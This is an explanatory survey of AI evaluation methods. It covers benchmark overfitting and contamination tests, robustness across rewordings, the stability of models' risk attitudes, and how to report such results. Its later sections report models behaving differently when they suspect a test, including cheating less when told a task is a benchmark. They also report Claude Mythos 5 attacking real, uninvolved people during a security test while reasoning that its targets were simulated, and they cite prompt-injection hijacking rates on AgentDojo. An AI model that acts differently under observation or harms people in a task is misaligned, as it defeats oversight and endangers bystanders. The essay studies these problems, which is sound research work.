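Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, turn this argument into a procedure called C-BOD (Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector). It works as follows:

1. A language model rewords every question and leaves the answer options alone. A setting called μ controls the temperature of this rewording model, and higher values are supposed to produce larger changes.
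2. The model under test answers both versions of each question.
3. The testers count b, the items it got right only with the original wording, and c, the items it got right only with the new wording.
4. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain.
5. If the p-value is below 0.05 and b is larger than c, C-BOD labels the model overfitted.

McNemar's test ignores the items whose result stayed the same. If the rewording had no effect on balance, an item that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, so b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

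χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c).

Suppose a model loses 70 items and gains 40. If each of these 110 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the expected number of losses would be 55, with a standard deviation of √110/2, or 5.2. The 70 losses are 2.86 standard deviations above 55. Squaring 2.86 gives 8.2, the same result as the formula, 30²/110. The probability of a value at least this large by chance is about 0.004, so C-BOD would label the model overfitted.

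The result depends on both the size of the drop and the number of items that changed. If the model had lost 330 items and gained 300, the net loss would still be 30, but the statistic would be only 1.4 and the p-value about 0.23.

#### Results on MMLU

Cohen-Inger and colleagues ran C-BOD on 27 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, using all 14,079 MMLU test questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions with μ at 0.5, 22 of the 27 models did significantly worse. The mean drop was 2.15% over all 27 models and 2.75% over the 22. The abstract gives only the larger mean.

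These are percentages of each model's own score, so a fall from 80% to 78% counts as 2.5%. The mean drop over all 27 models was about 1.4 percentage points.

For the second set of rewordings, the researchers raised μ to 1.0 and used DeepSeek's model instead of Claude. The mean drop was 1.87%, larger than for the first set, even though the higher μ was supposed to be the milder setting. Because the rewording model changed along with μ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of μ.

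Temperature also seems to be a poor measure of severity. On an automatic similarity scale where 1 means a near-perfect match, Claude's rewordings averaged 0.829 and DeepSeek's 0.883, so Claude's were further from the originals even though its temperature was lower. On GPQA, GPT-4o mini did all the rewording, and raising μ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the similarity only from 0.954 to 0.942.

The results for individual models should be read with some caution because a few rows of the published table are internally inconsistent. For example, Gemma 12B's accuracy rises from 68.71% to 68.77% after Claude's rewording, but the next column shows a net loss of 320 correct answers.

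### Checking the questions and ruling out chance

To check their rewordings, Cohen-Inger and colleagues measured how similar each one was to the original question and asked OpenAI's o3 whether an expert would give the same answer to both. Through these checks, they found and corrected problems in 1–2% of the rewordings. People also reviewed about 20% of the MMLU questions.

Some rewordings still had faults, including examples printed in the paper. One original question divides 7 by the reciprocal of an integer y, while the rewording divides 7 by y, which changes the equation from 7y = 4 to 7/y = 4. (Neither has a whole-number solution, so the paper may also have misprinted the original.) In a law question, the original ends with "he will most likely be found…", and the options complete the sentence, while the rewording asks for the most probable outcome. The researchers attribute the model's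 error to the new question being more open-ended, but that means the rewording changed the question.

A small share of faulty rewordings could produce the whole average drop of 1.4 points. If a faulty rewording halves the chance of matching the answer key, as in the earlier example, then faults in 4–5% of the rewordings would lower a score of 65% by that amount. The checks found a smaller share, but they may have missed some faulty rewordings.

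The judge also did not assess difficulty. Two questions can have the same answer while one is harder to read. For example, "Which of the following is NOT a characteristic of bacteria?" was reworded to ask which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". People might also make more mistakes on the second version. Testers could check this by timing people on both versions, as was done with the new questions in GSM1k.

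Chance is a less serious problem. Random variation in the answers adds to b and c about equally, so it makes a real loss harder to detect but does not create a net loss. With 14,079 questions, however, even a small loss will be statistically significant. If 10% of the results change and the score falls by 1 point, the p-value is well below 0.001.

The 22 significant results are also not independent evidence, because every model answered the same reworded questions. If rewording made a few hundred of those questions harder or removed a detail from them, most of the models would do worse. McNemar's test would correctly show that the drops were not due to chance, but it could not show that the models, rather than the questions, caused them.

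### Drops in models that have not overfitted

A model that is sensitive to wording can lose points after rewording even if it has never seen the benchmark. The four-score comparison uses a reworded fresh test set to separate this sensitivity from overfitting. C-BOD has no such set, so it attributes the whole drop to overfitting.

C-BOD's results on GPQA suggest that a drop after rewording does not prove overfitting. Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested six models with three settings of μ, and 13 of the 18 comparisons showed a significant drop. Yet the researchers believe that overfitting has had little effect on GPQA, which was fairly new and difficult for most models. If they are right, C-BOD is detecting something else. Scoring problems may have contributed, since two of the six models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

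In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used three detection methods to check 14 models for contamination by four well-known benchmarks. They kept the ten models that passed every check, then compared each model's results on original and changed questions.

Replacing words with synonyms still changed whether the models' answers were right on 6.5% of MMLU questions, and adding a meaningless web link before the question did so on 5.2%. Random sampling cannot explain these changes because the researchers always took the option with the highest probability. The figures include gains as well as losses, so they do not prove that the average score fell. The detection methods may have missed some contamination, but the results do show that a model can pass three contamination checks and still be sensitive to wording.

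Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of overfitting. Cohen-Inger and colleagues are mainly interested in models that depend on a benchmark's phrasing or format, even if they have not memorized any questions. If any dependence on the wording counts as overfitting, a drop proves overfitting by definition. But the drop then doesn't show that the original score is too high, because the model might do just as well on new questions with the same kind of phrasing.

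### Whether stronger models are more sensitive

Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that larger and more accurate open-weight models tended to lose more. For Claude's rewordings, they fit the line

drop (%) = 0.61 × ln(parameters in billions) + 1.30.

The predicted drop is 1.3% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.3% for one with 27 billion, which suggests that larger models depend more on the benchmark's phrasing.

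Random guessing could produce some of this trend. On a test with four options, a model that guesses every answer scores about 25%, and rewording can hardly lower its score. Suppose each model answers some questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the rest, and rewording turns 4% of the first group into guesses. A model with accuracy p then loses 4% of (p − 25%). At an accuracy of 28%, this is 0.1 percentage points, or 0.4% of its score. At 75%, it is 2 points, or 2.7% of its score. The stronger model seems more sensitive, although rewording affected the same share of the questions each model had answered without guessing. Llama 1B, one of the models that Cohen-Inger and colleagues describe as stable, scored 28% on the original questions.

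The trend also disappears among the five OpenAI models they tested.

| Model | Original score (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (% of score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 90.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 86.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The most accurate model had the smallest percentage drop, but all five models lost about the same number of points. This would happen if rewording had made a fixed group of questions harder or faulty.

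#### Evidence that robustness rises with accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that models become robust on a task as they master it. Nine open-weight models answered 100 questions from each of six datasets, which ranged from judging film reviews to GPQA. Each model answered every question in 24 configurations, made by combining:

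- two wordings of the prompt template
- two or four solved examples
- no added noise, spaces replaced with another character, or random text at both ends
- a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6.

The researchers counted a question as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On the film reviews, the models were 95–97% accurate and answered 81–94% of the questions consistently.

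They compare these figures with a baseline in which a model has the same chance of success on every question. At 97% accuracy, such a model would get 24 answers in a row right 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Real models do so much more often, but this shows only that their errors are concentrated in some questions, which would happen whenever questions differ in difficulty.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ more in consistency than one would expect from the overall correlation. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had nearly the same accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

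Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also looked at results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables introduced in *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025). Across its datasets, average accuracy and robustness had a correlation of 0.91. But on FinQA, a set of financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness and an accuracy of only 4%. ToRR measures robustness by how little an item's score varies between formats, so a model that fails almost every time also gets a high robustness score.

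#### How both findings could be true

Cohen-Inger and colleagues reworded the questions, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded only the template around them. A model that had memorized a question's exact words would still be given those words in the second study, unless an added character replaced the spaces. The wording of the template had no significant effect on average accuracy in any of the six datasets.

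They also measured different things. In this example, two imaginary models answer 1,000 questions before and after rewording:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original wording | 500 | 900 |
| Items lost | 105 | 35 |
| Items gained | 95 | 5 |
| Items with the same result | 80% | 96% |
| Drop (% of score) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| McNemar statistic | 0.5 | 22.5 |

The stronger model is much more stable on individual questions, but its gains offset a smaller share of its losses. C-BOD would therefore label the stronger model overfitted, but not the weaker one.

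Finally, Cohen-Inger and colleagues compared models on the same benchmark, while most of the variation in the other study came from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. All models could be more consistent on easy tasks even if stronger models lost more points within MMLU. To settle the question, researchers would need to reword the same questions for the same models and report both losses and gains.

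Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need to put as much effort into measuring robustness, because it will improve as accuracy does. Relying on accuracy is risky if a model has seen the benchmark. Its accuracy could then be too high, and its answers could stay the same in all 24 configurations because the configurations don't change the questions.

### Overfitting without a drop

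A model can also overfit without losing points after rewording. In Singh's experiment with invented programming tasks, for example, the advantage from training on hidden facts was almost unchanged after paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues tested this on ordinary benchmarks by deliberately contaminating their ten models.

They trained each model on the test questions and answers in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 unrelated examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the benchmark alone three times. They then tried 20 methods of changing the questions, 16 of which were supposed to preserve the meaning.

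The paper's main measure, "resistance", is the share of changed questions on which a model gets the same result before and after contamination. If a change removes the effect of having seen the original benchmark, resistance should be close to 100%. The table shows the share of results that contamination altered (100% minus resistance) for the intensive version.

| Change to the questions | TruthfulQA (%) | MMLU (%) | RepliQA (%) |
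|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.8 | 40.3 |
| Synonyms | 32.0 | 14.1 | 31.2 |
| Typos | 30.7 | 14.6 | 33.4 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 29.6 | 13.5 | 40.3 |
| Translation into Chinese | 30.9 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| Several changes combined (MPA) | 27.5 | 11.1 | 19.7 |

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, gives the clearest result. Training on its questions altered 31.3% of results and raised the models' accuracy by about 30 points on average, so nearly all of the altered results were gains. When the questions were reworded with synonyms, contamination still altered 32.0% of results. Most of the inflation probably remained after rewording, so a tester comparing scores before and after would have seen little of it.

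RepliQA's questions are about invented people and places, so the models could answer hardly any of them before training. Translating the questions into Chinese removed most of the effect, perhaps because the models could not use facts they had learned only in English. The same translation made almost no difference on MMLU.

None of the 16 meaning-preserving methods did significantly better than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. The combined method, MPA, worked better than most. It adds a scenario, rewords the question and options, adds wrong options and changes the order of the options. But on MMLU it also altered 31% of the results of models that had not yet been contaminated, which suggests it changed what the questions tested. In one case it added "In the United States" to a question about the voting age, which made the original answer wrong.

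Four other methods generated new questions on the same subject. After intensive contamination, only 4–11% of MMLU results on these questions differed from the results before contamination. But the new questions were much less comparable with the originals, and the language model that wrote them sometimes supplied a wrong answer.

The number of altered results does not directly measure inflation, because it includes losses as well as gains and because training on any new material would alter some answers. A control group of models trained on unrelated questions would show how many changes to expect. The distinction matters most on MMLU, where contamination raised accuracy by about 9 points but altered 15% of results.

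#### When rewording removes the whole advantage

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small models from scratch on web text that contained from 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores on the original problems rose sharply towards the maximum when the text contained about 100 copies or more.

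They then reworded the problems and kept the numbers the same. For models trained on up to 316 copies of the test set, scores fell to almost exactly zero, the same as for models not trained on it. Changing the numbers and keeping the wording had the same effect. In this experiment, a large drop after rewording revealed memorization.

Model size and ability may explain some of the difference. The models that Sun and colleagues contaminated had between 3 and 34 billion parameters and could already handle questions worded in many ways, so they may have matched reworded questions to the answers they had learned. The largest model in the other study had 344 million parameters and could solve almost no unfamiliar MATH problems.

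The length of the answer probably matters too. To recite a memorized solution, a model has to get a long series of tokens right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution about 2% of the time. On a multiple-choice test, it only has to produce one letter.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they raised the temperature from 0 to 1. For the largest model trained with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on short solutions and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400 tokens. The scores of models with little or no contamination fell by only about half. Raising the temperature could therefore be another way to look for memorized solutions, although it would need testing on larger models.

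Answer length is not a full explanation, because on GSM8K, where models also write out a solution, Sun and colleagues found that contamination altered nearly as many results with synonyms (25.8%) as with the original wording (26.3%).

A drop after rewording is strong evidence of overfitting only if it is much more common in models that have overfitted than in models that have not. Suppose 90% of overfitted models show a significant drop, but so do 80% of the others. A tester who initially thinks a model has a 50% chance of being overfitted should raise that to only 53% after seeing a drop. If just 5% of the others showed a drop, the tester should raise it to 95%. Testers can estimate these rates by running the procedure on models before and after deliberately contaminating them.

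### Using many formats to dilute memorized answers

If one rewording is not enough, testers could try many. ToRR presents each table in 35 formats. Seven are text formats, such as HTML, JSON or comma-separated values. The other 28 combine each of these seven with one of four changes to the table's structure, such as shuffling the rows. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that using so many formats helps address contamination.

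The later study of robustness uses 24 configurations on the grounds that varied prompts are less likely to match the training data exactly. For example, if a model had seen a dataset in only one of ToRR's 35 formats and gained 10 points in that format alone, its average over all 35 would rise by only 0.3 points.

This calculation assumes that the memorized answer is tied to the format, but the question and most of the names and numbers in the table stay the same in all 35 formats. A model that had learned to connect the question with its answer would not need to read the table. Its advantage would be 10 points in every format, so averaging would not reduce it.

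Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that no format consistently produced better results. Changing the text format changed any one model's overall accuracy by at most 6 points. This is some evidence against memorization tied to a single format, but one would also expect it if the models had memorized the answers in a way that works across formats.

Using many formats still makes rankings more reliable. On FinQA, the agreement between rankings of 14 models was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 when each ranking used one randomly chosen format, and 0.93 when each used 11 formats.

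### Evidence that needs no rewording

Some models can write out parts of a benchmark, which shows that they were exposed to it. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced most of HumanEval. The study counts an item only if the model writes the complete question, all the options or other required context, and the reference answer together, with no part of the item in the prompt. Differences in capitalization and spacing are ignored, but a paraphrase does not count.

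By this standard, ERNIE reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 35% of a version of GPQA. After answering one OpenBookQA question, it continued with other questions from the test set in their original order, and 14 of the next 15 matched completely. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval.

Such matches are hard to explain unless the items, or copies of them, were in the training data. One exception is WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. A model given one sentence can often produce the other, and all four models in the study reproduced 13–14% of the test set. The researchers therefore do not treat those matches as leaks.

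A low reproduction rate does not show that a model was never trained on the benchmark. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which contains the same programming problems as HumanEval with more tests. The strict matching rule probably rejected many matches because the two benchmarks use different reference programs. A model may also have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question. The method works best on base models because they readily continue a text after answering.

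If a model reproduces a test item, that shows it was exposed to the item, but not how much the exposure raised its score. Counting the reproduced items as wrong gives only an upper limit on the inflation. For ERNIE on GSM8K, that limit is 74 points. Exposure early in training may not raise the score much, because further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the copied test set in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment.

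Comparing ERNIE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which reproduced less than 1% of GSM8K, would be a useful test of C-BOD. If both models lost the same number of points on a reworded GSM8K, the drop would be a poor sign of overfitting.

Models that work as agents can also reveal exposure to a benchmark by giving details that a task omits but its hidden test uses. Terminal-Bench 4.0 sets tasks on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify the range of each voice. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test uses.

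An automatic judge looked for similar cases while the models worked normally. It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on nine of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on one. When the researchers asked for the instructions directly, K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and K3 on six. The judge may have counted some lucky or sensible guesses, but four exact voice ranges would be hard to guess.

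In an earlier report, which the study reproduces in part, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model continued to follow the old rule. This is stronger evidence of overfitting than a lower score, because the error matches a rule that was in the hidden test but not in the task.

Other detectors look for statistical traces of memorization, such as unusually high confidence in a benchmark's text, but these detectors can be unreliable for reasoning models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested detectors in two settings in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. In one setting, most detectors performed little better than random guessing, even though the models had trained on the benchmark.

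## Stability tests for behavior that has no correct answer

Some tests measure a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, such as a willingness to take risks. When rewording an arithmetic question changes a model's answer from 14 to 15, the answer key shows which is wrong. But no key shows which choice reflects the model's real attitude to risk if it accepts a gamble with one wording and turns it down with another.

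Without an answer key, testers can still check whether a model makes the same choice on both versions of an input, but agreement is weaker evidence. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on reworded versions of 19 science problems. Qwen3-30B was the most stable, with nearly unchanged results 79.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B. The problems had reference solutions, so the researchers could also see that Qwen's answers were further from those solutions than Hermes's. Testers can't make that comparison when measuring risk attitudes, because there is no reference solution.

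### Finding a certainty equivalent

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization Rethink Priorities, tests the stability of a model's attitude to risk with a game. The model chooses between a sure amount of tokens (points in the game, not pieces of text) and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is 10 tokens. The sure amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the 11 choices 50 times at temperature 1.

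The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model would choose each option half the time. Suppose a model takes a sure 8 tokens in 10 of 50 attempts, a sure 9 in 25 and a sure 10 in 40. Its certainty equivalent is 9. It is slightly risk-averse, because it values the gamble at 1 token less than the average payoff. To estimate this point, Mikaelson and colleagues fit a curve to the share of sure choices at each amount x:

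share = 1/(1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))).

The curve crosses 50% at x = −β₀/β₁.

A risk-neutral model, which chooses only by average payoff, should gamble when the sure amount is 9 or less and refuse when it is 11 or more. At 10, it could choose either. If it always takes the sure 10, its certainty equivalent is about 9.5, which the study treats as perfect neutrality. If it chooses at random at 10, its certainty equivalent is 10. The study describes GPT-4.1 mini, at 10.02, as risk-seeking, although a neutral model that chooses at random at 10 would be expected to have about the same figure.

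Testers can detect some faulty results without an answer key. For example, if a model accepts a sure 8 tokens but turns down a sure 12, its choices don't reflect a coherent attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues exclude conditions in which the choices don't follow a steady pattern, including several for the small model Qwen3-8B.

### Two measures of variation

The study separates two kinds of stability, which correspond to test-retest and parallel-forms reliability:

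- Sampling stability is how much the certainty equivalent varies when the prompt stays the same. The researchers simulate 50 new answers at each sure amount from the observed shares and fit the curve again. They repeat this 2,000 times, then convert the spread of the results into a standard deviation in tokens.
- Perturbation stability is how much the certainty equivalent varies between versions of the prompt. It is the highest value minus the lowest.

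Despite their names, both measures are larger for less stable models.

Four of the changes concern how the researchers ask for a choice: the order of the options, the answer format, whether all 11 sure amounts appear together, and whether the model has to explain its reasoning first. The others alter the text. The study reports 37 structural variants meant to keep the same information, but its appendix lists only 31, including the original. Some put the options in a table or replace "50%" with "5 in 10 times". Others rewrite the instructions in the style of a legal document, a game show or a detective story.

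The 31 semantic variants consist of the original prompt and 30 versions with something added. The additions fall into six groups:

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Other people's choices | Most people choose the certain amount in questions like this. |
| Audience | My financial advisor will review your answer. |
| Stakes | Tokens convert to compute credits for you. |
| Purpose of the exercise | This is part of an AI safety evaluation. |
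| Earlier choices | Last time, you chose the certain option, and it worked out well. |
| Unrelated matters | It is a Tuesday. |

### Results for older and newer models

Mikaelson and colleagues first tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, using only the four changes to how they asked for a choice. Both kinds of variation generally shrank from one generation to the next, with some exceptions among the smaller models. Larger models also varied less than smaller ones.

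The models became more risk-neutral at the same time. Among the full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smallest models changed less steadily, and their value fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 for GPT-5.4 nano. By GPT-5.6, models of every size were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The researchers then tested four frontier models on all the changes except the instruction to explain their reasoning. The table gives the variation in tokens.

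| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four models in every row of the table, but the paper's text describes it as "substantially more stable" than the others. This is probably a mistake, because a later passage describes the other three as near-perfectly stable.

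Sampling noise can't explain the spread in Opus 5's results. If the standard deviation of 0.312 is for a single round of answers, 50 rounds give a standard error of 0.312/√50, or about 0.04 tokens. The certainty equivalents of 30 variants with no real effect would then typically span about 0.2 tokens, far less than the 0.860 tokens spanned by the structural variants.

The zeros for the other models are less conclusive. The rows for structural and semantic variants cover only the 80% of variants whose results differed least, so about seven structural and six semantic variants could have had a large effect without appearing in the table. The sure amounts are also one token apart, so small shifts can go undetected. If a model switched sharply at 9.2 tokens with one wording and 9.8 with another, it would gamble at 9 and take the sure 10 both times, so the fitted value would be the same. Smaller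 shifts can be detected in a model that switches gradually, as Opus 5 seems to.

#### Refusals

The main analysis excludes the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many questions. In one scenario about how much autonomy an AI should have, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order of the options is no reason to refuse, so this difference is clear instability. A certainty equivalent based only on the answered questions would not show it.

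### Changes that may matter to the decision

Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability from consistency. A stable model gives the same result after changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new layout. A consistent model also behaves the same after larger changes, such as a new beneficiary or higher stakes. They consider stability desirable but say consistency may not be, because different situations can call for different attitudes to risk.

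The line about a financial advisor shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The study treats it as a test of stability, on the grounds that a genuine preference should not depend on who sees the answer. But "my financial advisor" suggests that the choice affects someone's money and that they want a prudent answer, so a model that became more cautious could be responding sensibly.

Another part of the study tests consistency by changing who benefits from the choice. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, 7.98 for a human and 9.48 for another AI. The researchers regard more caution on a human's behalf as reasonable, since people tend to be risk-averse. If the advisor line leads a model to respond as if it were choosing for a person, the same shift would count as instability in the advisor test but as sensitivity to context in the beneficiary test.

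The stakes are even harder to classify. "Tokens convert to compute credits for you" is a semantic variant in the stability test, while a prompt in which tokens determine how many extra GPU cores the model receives belongs to the consistency test. Two of the structural variants also include a statement that the model's goal is to maximize its tokens. This adds new information about what the user wants, and a similar sentence caused most of the instability in some of the study's realistic scenarios.

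This resembles the dispute over the small kiwis in GSM-NoOp, except that there is no reference answer. Testers can analyze each group of additions separately. "It is a Tuesday" and the other unrelated sentences show how much a model's behavior changes when the prompt gains any extra text. If the advisor line has a larger effect than these, the model is responding to its content, and testers can debate whether it should. The study also includes a matching line about a poker group, which helps show whether any audience has this effect or only a cautious one.

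### A disposition or a calculation

The three stable models may have a settled attitude to risk, or they may calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. The calculation gives the same answer however the researchers phrase the question, so it would produce both stability and risk neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues favor this explanation, and note in support that early OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they were given all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

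Older models could often do the calculation but did not always follow it. When models chose the option with the lower expected value, most still stated an expected value in at least 93% of cases, and it was rarely wrong. The older models often made these choices because of details in the scenario, which newer models were more likely to ignore. Among responses that followed the expected value, the share that did not discuss the scenario at all rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These figures come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they made their choices.

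A model can also be stable without maximizing expected value. In some scenarios, a low outcome triggered a definite consequence, such as a bridge closing. Models were risk-averse in these cases, but their certainty equivalents moved by only 1–6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes when the wording changed. In three other scenarios with no stated consequence, the certainty equivalents moved by 15–24%. The researchers tentatively suggest that models are stable whenever the prompt leads them to settle on a single rule, whatever it is.

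A rule that a model applies consistently can help predict what it will do in similar situations, but doesn't show that it will apply the same rule elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol valued a gamble at its expected value when that was $10, but at about 8% less as the stakes rose to $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 5% below expected value to 15% below. The prompt stated the expected value, so a failure to calculate it can't explain the change. The models may have become more risk-averse, or they may have treated each extra dollar as less valuable when the amounts were large.

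The choice of rule matters most in scenarios about the model's own power. In one, an AI could accept a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it may make without human review, or take a 50/50 gamble between 80 and 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble averaged 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, explaining that human oversight catches its errors. To find out how far such behavior extends, testers need scenarios in which expected value conflicts with other considerations, and odds other than the 50/50 used throughout this study.

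### Signs that the prompt is a test

Opus 5 may have accepted less autonomy because it values oversight, or because it recognized a test of whether AI systems seek power. Few stability tests include signs of testing among their stated changes to the input, although such signs may affect behavior. The risk study does include a line saying the exercise is an AI safety evaluation. But its original prompt already describes the task as "a choice game", so comparing the prompts with and without that line can't show what a model would do if it believed the decision was real.

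Current models often consider the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the nine models in the risk study, can also tell when it is being evaluated, according to research described in Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

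Because the thought of being tested arises in 96% of runs, the test reveals little about how Mythos 5.2 behaves without that thought. In 1,000 such runs, only about 40 would lack it. If the model misbehaved in 5% of those 40, the standard error of that rate would be about 3.4 percentage points, and those 40 runs might also differ from the rest in other ways.

The figure does not show that the model behaves differently outside tests. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it might raise that possibility just as often in ordinary use. Even a model that is certain it is being tested might act as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this evaluation invariance, which it distinguishes from evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test.

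Anthropic's own measure comes closer to measuring behavior. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show how much the awareness changed either model's behavior, or in which direction.

Testers can measure how a sign of testing affects behavior by adding one to the input and leaving the task unchanged. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. The added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and other signs may have less effect, because peralice chose the line that had seemed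 the most revealing in earlier tests. The rate in real use may also differ from 34%, since the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behavior under the same suspicion is weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only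 for the test.

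## How to report stability results

The words "robust" and "fragile" don't specify what the testers changed or which conclusion they were checking. If a model's score falls from 90% to 84% when testers reword the questions, its developer could call it robust because it still answers most questions correctly, while a competitor could call it fragile. The claim that the model scores above 80% is true with both wordings, but the claim that it scores above 85% is true only with the original. Both claims could fail under a change that nobody tried, such as adding typing errors.

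A statement about stability needs to specify which input changes it covers and what it claims about the model's scores under those changes. "The model scores above 80% with each of these five paraphrases" is narrower than "the model is robust", but readers can check it.

### Which answers stay the same

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, give a precise way to check a claim against several alternatives. They start with saved evidence D, such as the models' outputs, and a family F of acceptable methods for scoring it. The claim is a question q, such as "Which model comes first?" Each method f produces results V(f; D), and those results give an answer to q. The identified set contains every answer that some method in the family gives:

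I_q(D, F) = {q(V(f; D)) : f ∈ F}.

The claim holds across the family if every method gives the same answer. Two methods that give different answers are enough to show that the claim depends on the method.

Their main example is AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. The table shows the attackers' success rates under five ways of counting the same recorded attacks. A lower rate is better for the model.

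| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All available runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Shared tasks only, averaged over task groups | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Only runs in which the agent also completed the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst task group | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Qin and Tong include the first two methods in their primary family. They consider the other three relevant but disputed, so they add them only in a wider review family. Claude comes first with all five methods, so the identified set for "Which model comes first?" contains only Claude in both families. The primary family gives one full ranking, but the review family gives two because the last two methods put GPT-4o mini ahead of Gemini. The dispute therefore matters to someone choosing between those two models, but not to someone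 choosing the safest of the three.

An identified set does not account for chance. In another of Qin and Tong's cases, a run of Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than a run of Claude Sonnet 4 on average progress through 34 office tasks (36% to 22%) but lower on the share of tasks fully completed (12% to 15%). Haiku completed four tasks and Sonnet completed five, which is weak evidence that Sonnet was better at finishing tasks.

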